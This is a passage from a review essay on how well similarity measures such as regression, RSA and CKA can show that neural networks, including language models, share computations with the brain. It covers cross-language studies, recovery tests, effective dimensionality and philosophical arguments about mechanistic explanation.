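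The language of the training text also affects the match. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, used the *Little Prince* recordings from 112 English, Mandarin and French speakers. They mainly compared LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained mostly on English, with Baichuan2-7B, which has the same architecture and size but was trained mostly on Chinese. The table gives each model's correlation with activity in the language areas, divided by the noise ceiling.

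| Model | English | Mandarin | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

A different laboratory scanned each language group, so differences between columns could reflect the scanners or the participants. The reversal between the rows is more convincing because both models were compared with the same recordings in each column. It shows that a model's match depends heavily on its experience with the listener's language, which architecture alone would not explain.

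The absolute scores call for more caution. Guo and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.172 between multilingual BERT and the English speakers' recordings, more than ten times what Yang and colleagues found with the same model and recordings. Guo and colleagues analyzed only language areas and kept voxels separate, which would raise the average, but a gap this large probably has other causes too.

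Guo and colleagues found that the best layer in XLM-RoBERTa Large was layer 15 for English and French and layer 18 for Mandarin. Part of this difference came from the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It divided Mandarin words into 2.4 tokens on average and English words into 1.4, so the model had to combine more pieces for each Mandarin word. In a statistical model of the shift, accounting for the number of tokens per word reduced the difference from 1.8 layers to 0.7. Guo and colleagues treat this reduction of about 60% as an upper limit on the tokenizer's effect, because each Mandarin word may also carry more information.

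A preferred layer can therefore change because of how the text is split into tokens. This may help explain why Yang and colleagues found different maps of preferred layers in the three languages, though it cannot explain why English and French differed, since Guo and colleagues found the same best layers for both. Researchers comparing preferred layers across languages would need to match the number of tokens per word, or test models that process whole words, before attributing any remaining difference to the brain.

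## Can the similarity measures tell different computations apart?

Comparing trained and untrained networks helps show where a brain score comes from, but the score may still fail to distinguish one computation from another. Every similarity measure ignores certain differences between representations, so two networks that differ only in those ways receive the same score. Researchers can work out mathematically which differences a measure ignores. They can also test a measure by using a network with a known design in place of the brain and checking whether the measure identifies the right match.

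### What each measure ignores

Let X hold a layer's activations, with one row per stimulus, and let Q be an invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, Q⁻¹, undoes its effect. Replacing X with XQ remixes the layer, so that each new unit is a weighted sum of the old ones. An ordinary linear regression makes exactly the same predictions from XQ as from X, because it can replace its weights b with Q⁻¹b:

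XQ · Q⁻¹b = Xb.

Ridge regression is somewhat stricter, because Q⁻¹b may contain much larger weights than b and so incur a larger penalty.

CKA ignores only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. Rotating the activation patterns X by a matrix Q doesn't change the dot products that CKA compares, because QQᵀ = I and so (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. RSA behaves the same way if researchers measure dissimilarity as the distance between patterns. If they use correlation instead, some rotations change the score, because correlation first subtracts each pattern's average across units.

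| Change to a layer | Ordinary regression | CKA and distance-based RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate the whole representation | Same score | Same score |
| Multiply all activations by one number | Same score | Same score |
| Stretch the representation in one direction | Same score | Different score |
| Add extra copies of some units | Same score | Different score |

Neither column is right for every purpose. If neurons are noisy, later areas can't easily use a feature that barely changes their input, so how far a representation stretches in each direction could matter a great deal. But the stretching in a recording also depends on which neurons the electrodes happened to reach. Yamins and Nayebi note that uneven sampling has the same effect on RSA as adding extra copies of some units, so a low score could come from the experiment instead of the model.

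### A network worked out by hand

The simplest network in which function and representation come apart has two layers of weights and no nonlinear function. Its hidden layer, the layer between input and output, is h = W₁x, and its output is y = W₂h. Inserting a matrix and its inverse between the layers gives

y = W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x.

The new network has the hidden layer Qh and the same output as the old one for every possible input.

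Suppose the first layer passes on two inputs unchanged and the second adds them, so that y = x₁ + x₂. If Q triples the activity of the first hidden unit, changing the second layer's weight on that unit from 1 to 1/3 keeps the output the same.

| Stimulus | Inputs | Original hidden layer | Remixed hidden layer | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 0 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
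| C | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 2 |

RSA and CKA distinguish the two hidden layers, even though the networks compute the same function and a regression predicts either layer perfectly from the other. The squared distances for the pairs AB, AC and BC are 2, 1 and 1 in the original layer, and 10, 1 and 9 in the remixed layer. The RSA score, which is the correlation between these two sets of distances, is 0.59, and the CKA score is 0.85.

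The opposite error is also easy to produce. Two networks can share the original hidden layer while one outputs x₁ + x₂ and the other x₁ − x₂. Because their hidden layers are identical, regression, RSA and CKA all give perfect scores. But for stimulus C, the first network outputs 2 and the second outputs 0. If the inputs are independent and have equal variance, the networks' outputs are uncorrelated.

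*Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics Through Linear* (2025) helps to explain this result by showing that CKA is equivalent to the average agreement between two systems over many possible linear readouts. Identical hidden layers support identical readouts, so their average agreement is perfect even though each network uses only one readout, and the two readouts differ. Similarly, a model layer's match to V4 does not show which information later brain areas extract from V4.

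Comparing the outputs as well would reveal the difference between x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. This is a reason to value a match at several successive stages over a high score at one. But the stages of two systems can correspond in order without each pair matching accurately.

### How much freedom networks have

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025, *Not all solutions are created equal*) worked out every way a two-layer linear network can solve a task with the smallest possible error. The matrix Q accounts for only part of the variation among these solutions, because the hidden layer can also carry information the task does not need, as long as the readout cancels it. In one example, they arranged the hidden layer's responses to a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still performed its task perfectly.

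Some solutions are much more constrained. When either the hidden activity and readout weights or the weights of both layers are as small as possible, the task and the training data fully determine which stimuli produce similar hidden activity. Braun and colleagues call these representations "task-specific" and the unconstrained ones "task-agnostic".

They then simulated how this affects comparisons between networks. In ten runs, networks drifted at random among solutions of one type without changing the function they computed. On average, linear regression predicted one network's hidden layer from another's only slightly better when the two computed the same function than when they computed different ones. The type of solution affected the predictions much more. When the functions differed, predictions were best from task-agnostic hidden layers, because these carry more of the input, including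 the irrelevant parts. When the functions were the same, predictions were worst from a task-specific layer to a task-agnostic one.

RSA was no more reliable. Its scores varied unpredictably whenever one of the networks was task-agnostic, whether or not the networks computed the same function. The scores were constant only when both networks were task-specific, and even then the two kinds of task-specific network did not get a perfect score when they computed the same function.

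These networks are very simple, and Braun and colleagues say the exact results depend on the task and settings. But they found similar freedom in a nonlinear network trained to recognize handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the label it gave any training image.

Real networks may not use this freedom. Braun and colleagues calculated that the need to tolerate noise in the weights favors task-specific representations, but the need to tolerate noise in the input or to perform well on new data does not. Brains have fluctuating synapses, and the usual training method for networks tends to find solutions with small weights, so both may end up with task-specific representations. In that case, a match would partly reflect a shared need for robustness, not only a shared function.

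### The reply from hard tasks

Yamins and Nayebi conclude nearly the opposite. They argue that when a task is hard enough, the choice of measure hardly matters, and that researchers should stop looking for the right one. Their argument depends on a nonlinear function, which the linear example lacks.

Suppose each unit computes max(z, 0), so that its response has a kink where z crosses zero. One network has units with inputs z₁ and z₂, and another has units with inputs z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. A linear map converts one network's activity into the other's before the nonlinear function is applied, but not afterward, because the kinks lie along different lines and a linear map cannot move them. So if a linear map relates two networks of these units both before and after the nonlinear function, their units must correspond one to one, apart from rescaling.

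Yamins and Nayebi prove that the fraction of matching units is at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the fewest units a network of that design needs for the task. If a task needs 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60% must match. They also prove that if two networks match up to a linear map at the last layer, their units must also match at the layer before, and so on toward the input, apart from rare exceptions.

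The second theorem assumes that networks are minimal, meaning they have no redundant units, and that learning does not lead them to the rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi list both assumptions as topics for future work. Braun and colleagues' strictest manipulations of nonlinear networks preserve the output for every input. These manipulations include adding duplicate or unused units, which minimality rules out. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much redundancy real brains and networks contain. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favors minimal brains because they save energy.

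Even if brains are minimal, the theorems do not yet apply to published brain scores. They assume two closely matched networks, but encoding models often leave much of the explainable variance unexplained. The possible error also grows as the argument moves back through the layers, by a factor that Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated for any real architecture. The theorems support weaker conclusions about language models, because the one-to-one match does not hold in the residual stream, where researchers usually take a transformer's representations.

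### Recovery tests

In a recovery test, researchers record from an artificial network as if it were a brain and then compare several candidate models with the recordings. Because they know which model produced the data, they can check whether that model scores highest.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) began *System Identification of Neural Systems* by comparing a range of image models with recordings from macaque visual areas. Very different architectures scored almost the same, with standard deviations across models of 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. The models might have been equally good, or the method might not have been able to tell them apart.

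To find out, they replaced the macaque with each of six networks in turn: three convolutional networks, the recurrent network CORnet-S, a transformer, and MLP-Mixer. They showed each stand-in 3,200 pictures of computer-rendered objects and sampled 3,000 units from each of its layers. The candidates had the same six architectures and were trained on the same images. In all but one case, the correct candidate (the one with the stand-in's architecture) had started from different random weights than the stand-in.

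With ridge regression, the correct architecture scored highest for most layers but not all. For some layers of ResNet18, a feedforward network, the recurrent CORnet-S scored higher. A neuroscientist with those data would have wrongly concluded that the "brain" had recurrent connections. CKA always ranked the correct architecture first, although some wrong ones came close. The gap widened when Han and colleagues included every unit instead of a sample.

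This test was easy because the recordings had no noise and the right answer was among the candidates. A harder version left out the exact architecture and tested only whether the measures could identify the stand-in brain as a convolutional network or a transformer. It compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three stand-ins. Regression did not significantly separate the two families in 10 of the stand-ins' layers, and CKA did not in 15. Comparisons with real brains are more like this harder version, because the brain's own architecture is not among the candidates. The result also weakens Nonaka and colleagues' inference from brain hierarchy scores that feedforward connections dominate in the visual cortex.

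How well the test identified the correct model depended heavily on the choice of images. Han and colleagues measured this with the index (c − w)/(c + w), where c is the correct model's score and w is the average score of the wrong ones. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, give an index of 0.14. The index was lower for pictures of textures and noise than for photographs or rendered objects. This held for every stand-in brain, even in early layers. Han and colleagues used only 135 texture and noise images, compared with about 3,000 in each of the other sets, which may explain part of the gap.

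The same texture images are a standard test for V1 and V2. Yamins and Nayebi cite the images' small number and specialized content to dismiss results in which V2 matched a later layer than V4. That objection seems fair, but it applies equally to results from these images that show the expected order.

Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. They suggest that the scores may be close to the limit of what this kind of measure can reveal about architecture, rather than that the macaque visual cortex is as similar to AlexNet as a second AlexNet is.

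Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, added realistic noise, using human choices instead of brain recordings. In the THINGS odd-one-out experiment, people looked at three pictures and chose the one that fitted least well with the others. A model predicts this choice from the similarities S between the three pictures. The probability that it picks picture a is

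exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)],

where T sets how random the choices are. If T is 1 and the similarities are 2 for b and c, 1 for a and c, and 0 for a and b, the model picks a 67% of the time.

Avitan and Golan fitted a linear transformation to the features of each of 20 image networks to predict about 4.5 million human choices. They then adjusted the randomness of the simulated choices to make them as variable as people's. Each network in turn generated artificial choices, and the researchers fitted new transformations for all 20 networks to predict them.

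With a few thousand training trials, the network that had generated the choices ranked first less than 20% of the time. With 100,000 trials, a typical size for such experiments, it ranked first less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million trials, less than 80% of the time. Chance would be 5%, so the data carried some information about the source, but a published ranking would often have put the wrong model first. Limiting every network to 500 features did not help, so differences in the number of fitted weights were not the cause. Asking only for the general type of network did not help much either. The test identified the type of training 73.7% of the time and the type of architecture 70.3% of the time.

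The errors were systematic. A version of CLIP, which learns from captioned images, often fit the choices best when another network had generated them. Networks whose features had to change most to fit the human choices were the hardest to identify as the source. When Avitan and Golan let the transformation change the features more, predictions of human choices improved but the source became harder to identify. They recommend using pictures chosen to make models disagree and limiting the transformation more tightly, for example based on how much individuals differ, as in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025).

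They caution that these percentages cannot be applied to brain data, which contain many continuous signals instead of one choice per trial. Neither recovery study directly tested preferred layers. A closer test of hierarchy claims would use the noisy responses of several layers of one network as the "brain areas" and check whether other networks recover the order of those layers.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) comes closer to a brain by using a simulated zebrafish whose circuit, from the retina to the motor system, the researchers already knew. An automated search found models that predicted held-out activity as well as any existing model but failed on new kinds of stimuli because they relied on statistical shortcuts. Adding information about the circuit's structure to the search was enough to recover the mechanism.

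Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, tested whether the measures would detect a deliberate change to a network. They trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and gave some of them an extra objective that changed how the units were organized by function. RSA, CKA and a measure that finds the best rotation between two representations showed no significant change, although the two groups of networks relied on different parts of the input and had differently arranged weights.

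### Effective dimensionality

Some models may predict the brain well because their activity varies in many directions. Effective dimensionality measures this. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along a layer's principal components, a common definition is

ED = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

Four components with equal variance give an ED of 4. If the variances are 9, 1, 1 and 1, the ED is only 1.7, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

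This property matters because ridge regression shrinks the weights on weak directions more. It multiplies the weight it would otherwise give a direction by s/(s + λ), where s is the direction's strength (the sum of the squared activations along it) and λ is the penalty. With a penalty of 10, a direction of strength 90 keeps 90% of its weight and a direction of strength 1 keeps 9%. A layer that spreads its variance widely therefore has more directions that the regression can use.

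Elmoznino and Bonner reported in 2024 that networks with higher effective dimensionality better predicted activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and humans. They interpreted high dimensionality as a real property of good models, since the same networks also learned new categories more easily. Alternatively, high dimensionality could be a confound that helps the regression fit the brain data whatever the network computes.

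The linear networks support the second interpretation, because the hidden layers that best predicted networks with different functions carried the most irrelevant information. Avitan and Golan's results also support it. The higher a network's effective dimensionality after fitting, the less its predictions stood out from those of its competitors, even on choices it had generated. Yamins and Nayebi argue that the order of the layers rules out such a confound, but this holds only if dimensionality does not change steadily with depth. Researchers can check this by reporting dimensionality for every layer.

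Canatar and colleagues (2023) offer a way to separate the two interpretations by splitting the prediction error into parts that depend on the spread of the model's variance, how well its main directions line up with the neural responses, and the amount of training data. Many networks reached similarly low errors for different reasons. High dimensionality helps only if the brain's responses depend on the extra directions, so the alignment of those directions is better evidence of a shared representation than the overall score. Dimensionality may not be the main factor, though, and Avitan and Golan cite Conwell and colleagues' large survey as a contrasting view.

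Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* that neuroscientists never agreed on what makes a model good, adopted predictive accuracy as a substitute, and then selected models to maximize it. As evidence, they cite a case in which the most predictive models contradicted key properties of the neural circuit. They describe this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. In their view, the field has mostly been rediscovering the general properties of linear regression.

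That criticism is too strong if applied to all brain scores. Regression separates trained networks from untrained ones in higher visual areas, and language models from protein models, by margins too large to come only from small quirks of the fitting procedure. The criticism is much stronger against rankings of good models whose scores differ by two or three hundredths.

### When the measures disagree

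Soni and colleagues, in a preprint first posted in 2024 and revised in July 2026, argue that conclusions about how well networks match the brain depend strongly on the measure. According to Yamins and Nayebi, the correlation across models was 0.73 between ridge regression and RSA, 0.67 between ridge regression and CKA, and 0.64 between RSA and CKA. If the scores follow a normal distribution, even a correlation of 0.73 means that two measures disagree about which of two randomly chosen models is better about 24% of the time, and 0.64 means they disagree 28% of the time. RSA and CKA have the lowest correlation even though they are the most closely related mathematically. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes some versions of the two as essentially identical, so details such as how researchers center the data must account for much of the disagreement between them.

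Researchers have tried to settle the question by finding out which measure best tracks something else, but the answer depends on what they choose:

- **Behavior.** *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) finds that CKA and the rotation-based measure track differences in networks' behavior better than linear regression does. Yamins and Nayebi object that many of the networks in that comparison had random filters and performed poorly.
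- **Anatomy.** Acosta, Conwell and colleagues judged measures by how well they reflect the anatomy of the cortex. The best were those that compare activity patterns directly, as regression does, instead of comparing tables of similarities.
- **Types of network.** *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that stricter measures separate families of models more reliably than regression.

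These findings are compatible, because a measure can work well for one purpose and poorly for another. But a brain score can only be interpreted in light of the measure that produced it. Even scores meant to capture the same general quality can disagree. In *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues found that models' neural and behavioral scores correlated only weakly, and sometimes negatively.

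The choice of similarity measure may also explain some contradictory claims about model size. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* describes a regression-based benchmark in which brain scores rose with object-recognition accuracy and then leveled off. By contrast, one study that used RSA found that larger models did not match human similarity judgments any better, and another found that more complex models matched neural activity less well. These studies also used different data, so the measure may not be the only reason they disagree.

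Some findings do hold across different measures. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* reports that the features many image networks share are also the ones that best match the visual cortex. The result was much the same with ridge regression, regression without a penalty, and a one-to-one pairing of features with no fitted mixture. Because it held even with one-to-one pairing, the result is unlikely to come from the flexibility of regression.

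The evidence for the ordered correspondence is thinner. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) used RSA and CKA to compare the same layers and visual areas in five people. Both measures gave their highest scores for higher visual cortex with the middle-to-deep layers of AlexNet. But with CKA, the sixth layer's match to higher visual cortex (0.46) was no better than the fourth layer's match to V2 and V3. These results support a coarse order across a few areas.

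*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* combines several measures and recovers a clearer hierarchy of the ventral stream from neural recordings than any single measure does. But this can show that the hierarchy is real only if researchers first choose the combination on grounds other than whether it gives the hierarchy they expected. The choice of measure can matter a lot, since in Storrs and colleagues' study, the layers of trained networks that best matched V1 and IT were at nearly the same depth until the researchers reweighted the features.

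Few studies check this directly. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) repeats its main analyses with RSA and CKA but, to limit computation, does not reselect layers for those measures. The check therefore tests whether the overall scores are robust, but not whether V1 or IT would match a different layer under RSA or CKA.

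## When does predicting brain activity count as evidence of shared computation?

Even a perfect similarity measure would show only how alike two patterns of activity are, not why. Many neuroscientists treat a close match as evidence that a model and the brain share a computation. Critics answer that a match can arise in too many other ways to support that inference. The two sides disagree partly about the logic of the inference and partly about what it takes to explain a brain.

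### The logical objection

Written out, the argument behind many brain-alignment papers has three steps:

1. If a model and the brain share a computation, the model's activity will predict the brain's activity.
2. The model's activity predicts the brain's activity.
3. Therefore, the model and the brain share a computation.

The conclusion does not follow, because step 1 allows a good prediction to have other causes. This mistake is called affirming the consequent. Someone reasoning the same way could conclude from a wet street that it had rained, when a street-cleaning truck had wet it. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin translated claims from published papers into formal logic and argued that researchers often make this mistake when they infer the brain's mechanism from a model's fit.

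Two systems can predict each other accurately without computing in the same way. On a clear day, a sundial predicts the reading of a quartz watch almost perfectly, and vice versa, because both track the time of day. Similarly, a model's activity could predict a brain area's activity simply because both respond to the same photographs or the same story.

A low score can make a shared computation less likely, but it doesn't strictly refute one. It would do so if a shared computation guaranteed a match, but step 1 is not a guarantee either. Recordings are noisy and sample few neurons, and RSA and CKA rated the hidden layers of the linear networks in the previous section as different even though the networks computed the same sum.

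### How much a match should change the odds

Defenders of brain alignment can accept all of this, because scientists rarely prove a hypothesis by deduction. In 1919, astronomers found that starlight bends near the sun by roughly the amount Einstein's theory predicted. Treated as a deduction, the argument from this observation to the theory also affirms the consequent. The observation was still good evidence for the theory, because it would have been surprising if the theory were false.

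Bayes' theorem puts this reasoning into numbers. The probability of a shared computation, given a match, is

P(shared | match) = P(match | shared) · P(shared) / [P(match | shared) · P(shared) + P(match | not shared) · P(not shared)].

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model and a brain area share a computation. If they do, the researcher expects to find a match 90% of the time, allowing for noisy recordings. If they don't, the researcher still expects a match 70% of the time, because many competent networks would predict the area anyway. A match then raises the probability of a shared computation from 20% to only 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.56), or about 24%. The match is real and the model predicts well, but this is weak evidence of shared computation.

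Now suppose the researcher controls for trivial explanations, such as slow drifts in the recording and features like sentence length. Without a shared computation, a match would survive this control only 10% of the time. If the match survives, the probability of a shared computation rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. The table shows two other outcomes.

| Observation | Chance if shared | Chance if not shared | Probability of a shared computation afterward |
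|---|---|---|---|
| A match without controls | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| A match that survives a good control | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| A match that survives a control that also removes some real signal | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| No match after a good control | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.03 |

A brain score is stronger evidence of shared computation when rival models score much lower. A model that explains 80% of the explainable variance provides little support if most of its rivals explain 78%. A much smaller score could provide more support if no rival came near it.

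Repeating an uncontrolled study often adds little evidence, because laboratories that use the same kind of images, regression and network usually share the same confound. If ten laboratories each found a match and their results were independent, the probability in the example would rise from 0.20 to about 0.76. But if a shared confound produces one match, it will produce all ten, and the probability will stay close to 0.24. A single study with a new control can therefore provide more evidence than many replications.

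Nobody knows the true value of the 0.7, but recovery tests estimate it directly by measuring how often the wrong network matches the data, as it sometimes did in Han and colleagues' study. For language models, Feghhi and colleagues point out that researchers can infer shared principles only if the part of the activity that the model predicts reflects core elements of language processing. They found that sentence length, position and word vectors accounted for most of that part in their data, which suggests that a match was likely with or without a shared computation. Paris and Finn add that an encoding model's success shows that a linear readout can extract the relevant information from a layer, but not which of the layer's components supply it.

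The same reasoning applies to the order of the layers. Random matching would put four areas in the right order one time in 24. But receptive fields grow along both the network and the visual cortex, so an ordered match without a shared computation is much more likely than that, perhaps closer to the 0.7 in the example. A test that held receptive-field size constant while varying the number of processing steps would make such a match less likely.

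### Mechanism at a chosen level of detail

Two systems can share a computation when described coarsely but differ when described in detail. A network has no ion channels and usually no spikes, so at the most detailed level it certainly doesn't do what the brain does. The calculation instead treats "shared computation" as a single hypothesis that is either true or false.

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins address this question in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2024), a pair of papers that start from an established account of mechanistic explanation. On that account, a model explains a mechanism if the model's variables correspond to the mechanism's parts and activities, and the dependencies between those variables correspond to the causal relations between the parts. Critics say that artificial networks fail this test because their units are not neurons.

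Cao and Yamins reply that every mechanistic model leaves something out, including the ones neuroscientists already accept. Describing a neuron by its average firing rate, for example, omits the timing of individual spikes. Cao and Yamins therefore ask for a model that is abstract but still detailed enough to run, meaning that it can process a stimulus through to a result. They also require researchers to map models onto brains by the same principles used to map one animal's brain onto another's. In their view, a network that meets both requirements is a mechanistic model of the brain area, not just a summary of its responses.

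This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that networks are too simple, since no useful model of the visual cortex could include every molecule. But the account requires a model to match both the brain's parts and the dependencies between them, and brain scores mainly test the match between parts. An encoding model tests whether some layer corresponds to V4. It does not test whether V4 depends on V1 in the way that the layer depends on earlier layers, because researchers fit a separate regression for each area. A shared hierarchy is a claim about those dependencies. St-Yves and colleagues built a model from four separate networks that predicted V1 through V4 accurately, even though its version of V4 received no input from its version of V1.

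### The argument from hard tasks

Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle also gives a reason to expect shared mechanisms before looking at any brain recordings. The harder a task is, the fewer widely different solutions it has for a network of a given size. Many different networks could tell a black square from a white one, but far fewer could name a thousand kinds of object from any angle, in any light and against any background. So if a brain and a network both solve a hard task, they probably solve it in similar ways.

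In the Bayesian example, this argument concerns the starting probability. If it persuades the researcher to start at 0.6 instead of 0.2, even the uncontrolled match, with chances of 0.9 and 0.7, leaves a probability of 0.66, about as high as the controlled match did from a start of 0.2. Much of the disagreement about brain scores may come from different starting probabilities. People who accept contravariance see each match as confirming what they already had reason to expect, while skeptics see it as one of many that any good network would produce.

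Yamins and Nayebi formalized the principle in 2026. Their main theorem, described in the previous section, guarantees a minimum share of matching units that depends on how many units the task needs. They count a unit as "used" only if its weighted input goes both above and below zero during the task and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. A unit that fails either condition adds no nonlinear step that the task needs. They define a task's difficulty for a given layer as m, the smallest number of used units with which any network of that general design can reach a given error.

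The definition makes the principle precise, but it also shows how much has to be true before the theorem applies to a brain:

- **The layer has to be narrow.** If a task needs 600 units, the theorem guarantees a match for only 10% of a 6,000-unit layer. Large modern networks have far more units than most tasks are likely to require.
- **Researchers need a lower limit on m.** A trained network that uses 800 units shows only that m is 800 or less. Finding the smallest possible solution is much harder than finding a solution.
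- **The networks already have to match.** The theorem applies only to networks that a linear map already relates at two adjacent layers. It does not prove that two networks that solve the same task will match in the first place. Yamins and Nayebi cite an earlier result by Nayebi that comes closer to this. If two minimal systems both approach the best possible performance on the same tasks, an invertible map must exist between them. But an invertible map can be arbitrarily complicated, and brain scores rely on linear ones.
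- **Both systems have to be layered in similar ways.** The proofs compare layer with corresponding layer in two feedforward networks.

The last assumption matters most for claims about hierarchy. A theorem that assumes two networks have a similar layered design cannot be evidence that the brain has that design. It could show that, if the brain is organized as a comparable stack of layers, its stages are likely to correspond in detail to the network's. Yamins and Nayebi prove versions that tolerate small mismatches between the representations, but these versions still assume a similar design.

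The principle also applies only if the brain and the network face the same task. Object recognition is part of what the ventral stream supports, but people also use vision to reach, walk, avoid obstacles and read faces. If the visual cortex has to satisfy all those demands, its solution may differ from that of a network that only names objects. Defenders can rightly answer that extra demands make the brain's task harder and leave it even fewer solutions, but the network's solution doesn't have to be one of them. The argument would be more convincing for networks that face a similar range of demands.

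### The case from psychology

Some psychologists doubt that a match between a network and the brain means much. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that the usual tests measure how well a network predicts responses to natural images, without testing which features of the images are responsible. They also argued that networks account for almost none of the findings from psychological research on vision.

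Natural images make it hard to tell which features a system uses, because those features tend to occur together. Suppose a network recognizes cats by the texture of their fur and the visual cortex recognizes them by shape. In ordinary photographs, things with fur tend to have animal shapes, so the network's texture units will predict the cortex's shape responses. The prediction would fail only on images that separate texture from shape, such as a cat's outline filled with the texture of elephant skin. A few dozen such images might therefore reveal a difference that a thousand more photographs would not.

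The 2022 article drew many published replies, and several commentators took it as a call to abandon deep networks. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues answer that researchers should instead keep working with networks but change their architectures, training and tasks to account for psychological results. They also want the field to stop ruling out models of vision that cannot process photographs.

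One of their examples is JIM, a model from 1992 that recognizes simple line drawings by the parts of an object and the relations between them. It accounts for people's sensitivity to how parts fit together, and current networks do not. But JIM cannot take photographs as input, so it would get a low brain score or none at all. Ranking models only by brain score would therefore favor networks that miss this aspect of human vision over a model that explains it.

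Bowers and colleagues also cite evidence about the hierarchy itself. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, who wrote one of the commentaries, report that with higher-quality brain data, the correspondence between network levels and visual areas disappears for familiar objects, and the scores fall dramatically for unfamiliar ones. RSA scores also drop sharply when experimenters manipulate the images to test a hypothesis. These results fit the idea that natural images inflate the match, because a real correspondence should be easier to see in better data.

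Their general conclusion, that networks do well at predicting the brain only "when there is no attempt to rule out confounds", goes further than the evidence. Yamins and colleagues ruled out object categories as the whole explanation of their match with IT, and Kell and colleagues ruled out selectivity for speech and music as the source of their auditory order. The results held under these controls, though other confounds remain. The evidence better supports the criticism that most studies rule out only one or two confounds, and that few choose stimuli specifically so that the competing explanations make different predictions.

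### Parts, operations and where they belong

In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, the philosophers Grujičić and Illari ask what would make a comparison mechanistic. They borrow William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's account of how scientists discover mechanisms. In this account, researchers divide a system into parts and its overall ability into operations, then work out which part carries out which operation. The evidence allows many ways of making either division, but researchers can start to trust their divisions when the operations fit neatly into the parts.

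Bechtel uses memory as an example. Before researchers understood the role of the hippocampus, as far as they knew, the visual system might have stored visual memories and the auditory system auditory ones. Evidence that the hippocampus helps to encode memories in general gave them a reason to think that "encoding memories" was a real operation and that the hippocampus was a real part.

Grujičić and Illari argue that RSA and encoding models do not provide evidence of shared computation. An encoding model combines a network's units into a weighted sum, sometimes called a "synthetic neuron". The weights come from the brain data, so the network itself may not use that combination of units when it recognizes an object. RSA has a similar problem because different dissimilarity measures pick out different properties of the same activity, and researchers seldom give a theoretical reason for their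 choice of measure.

They see more promise in intervention studies, such as Sexton and Love's, which replaced a network layer's activity with brain activity. Yet they conclude that even these studies do not yet provide an explanation, because the studies assign operations to parts in contradictory ways. For example, encoding analyses usually match V4 to an intermediate layer, but in Sexton and Love's study, V4 activity drove the network best when it replaced the activity of a late layer. If the network's layers correspond to stages of the brain's mechanism, V4 cannot match both.

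One reply is that the two methods measure different parts of V4's activity. That would remove the contradiction, but it would also mean that no single layer corresponds to V4. A correspondence that depends on the method can still be informative, but it is a weaker claim than saying that V4 and a particular layer carry out the same step.

### Nastase and Murphy on language models

In the same dispute over language models, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* that these models succeed because of two principles that also apply to the brain. In their account, the models represent every kind of linguistic structure as patterns of activity across many units in one high-dimensional space, and they learn those patterns from the statistics of language in context, without built-in rules. Nastase also reviewed the preprint by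 Hadidi and colleagues.

They mainly argue against the view that the brain processes language with symbolic rules, in separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning. They cite fMRI studies in which the same language areas responded to both grammar and meaning. In one, Kumar, Sumers and colleagues used BERT's attention heads, the components that combine information across words, to predict brain activity while people listened to stories. The heads predicted this activity much better than a description of each sentence's grammatical dependencies that ignored the context.

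The evidence most relevant to hierarchy comes from Goldstein and colleagues, who used three sets of vectors from Whisper to predict brain activity recorded with electrodes during about 100 hours of natural conversation. Vectors from early in the part of Whisper that processes sound best predicted activity at a small set of electrodes in sensory and motor areas. Vectors from the end of that part predicted activity at a broader set, especially in the superior temporal gyrus during listening. Vectors from the part that produces text best predicted activity in higher language areas, such as the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus. All three sets outperformed symbolic features such as speech sounds and parts of speech. Nastase and colleagues call the result a "soft hierarchy" because many electrodes responded to a mixture of speech and meaning.

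Any system that understands speech would probably show this ordered correspondence, as it would the order that Shimizu and colleagues found. The comparison with symbolic features shows only that a list of speech sounds and parts of speech describes the activity incompletely. Someone can believe that the brain applies rules without expecting such a list to describe its activity well.

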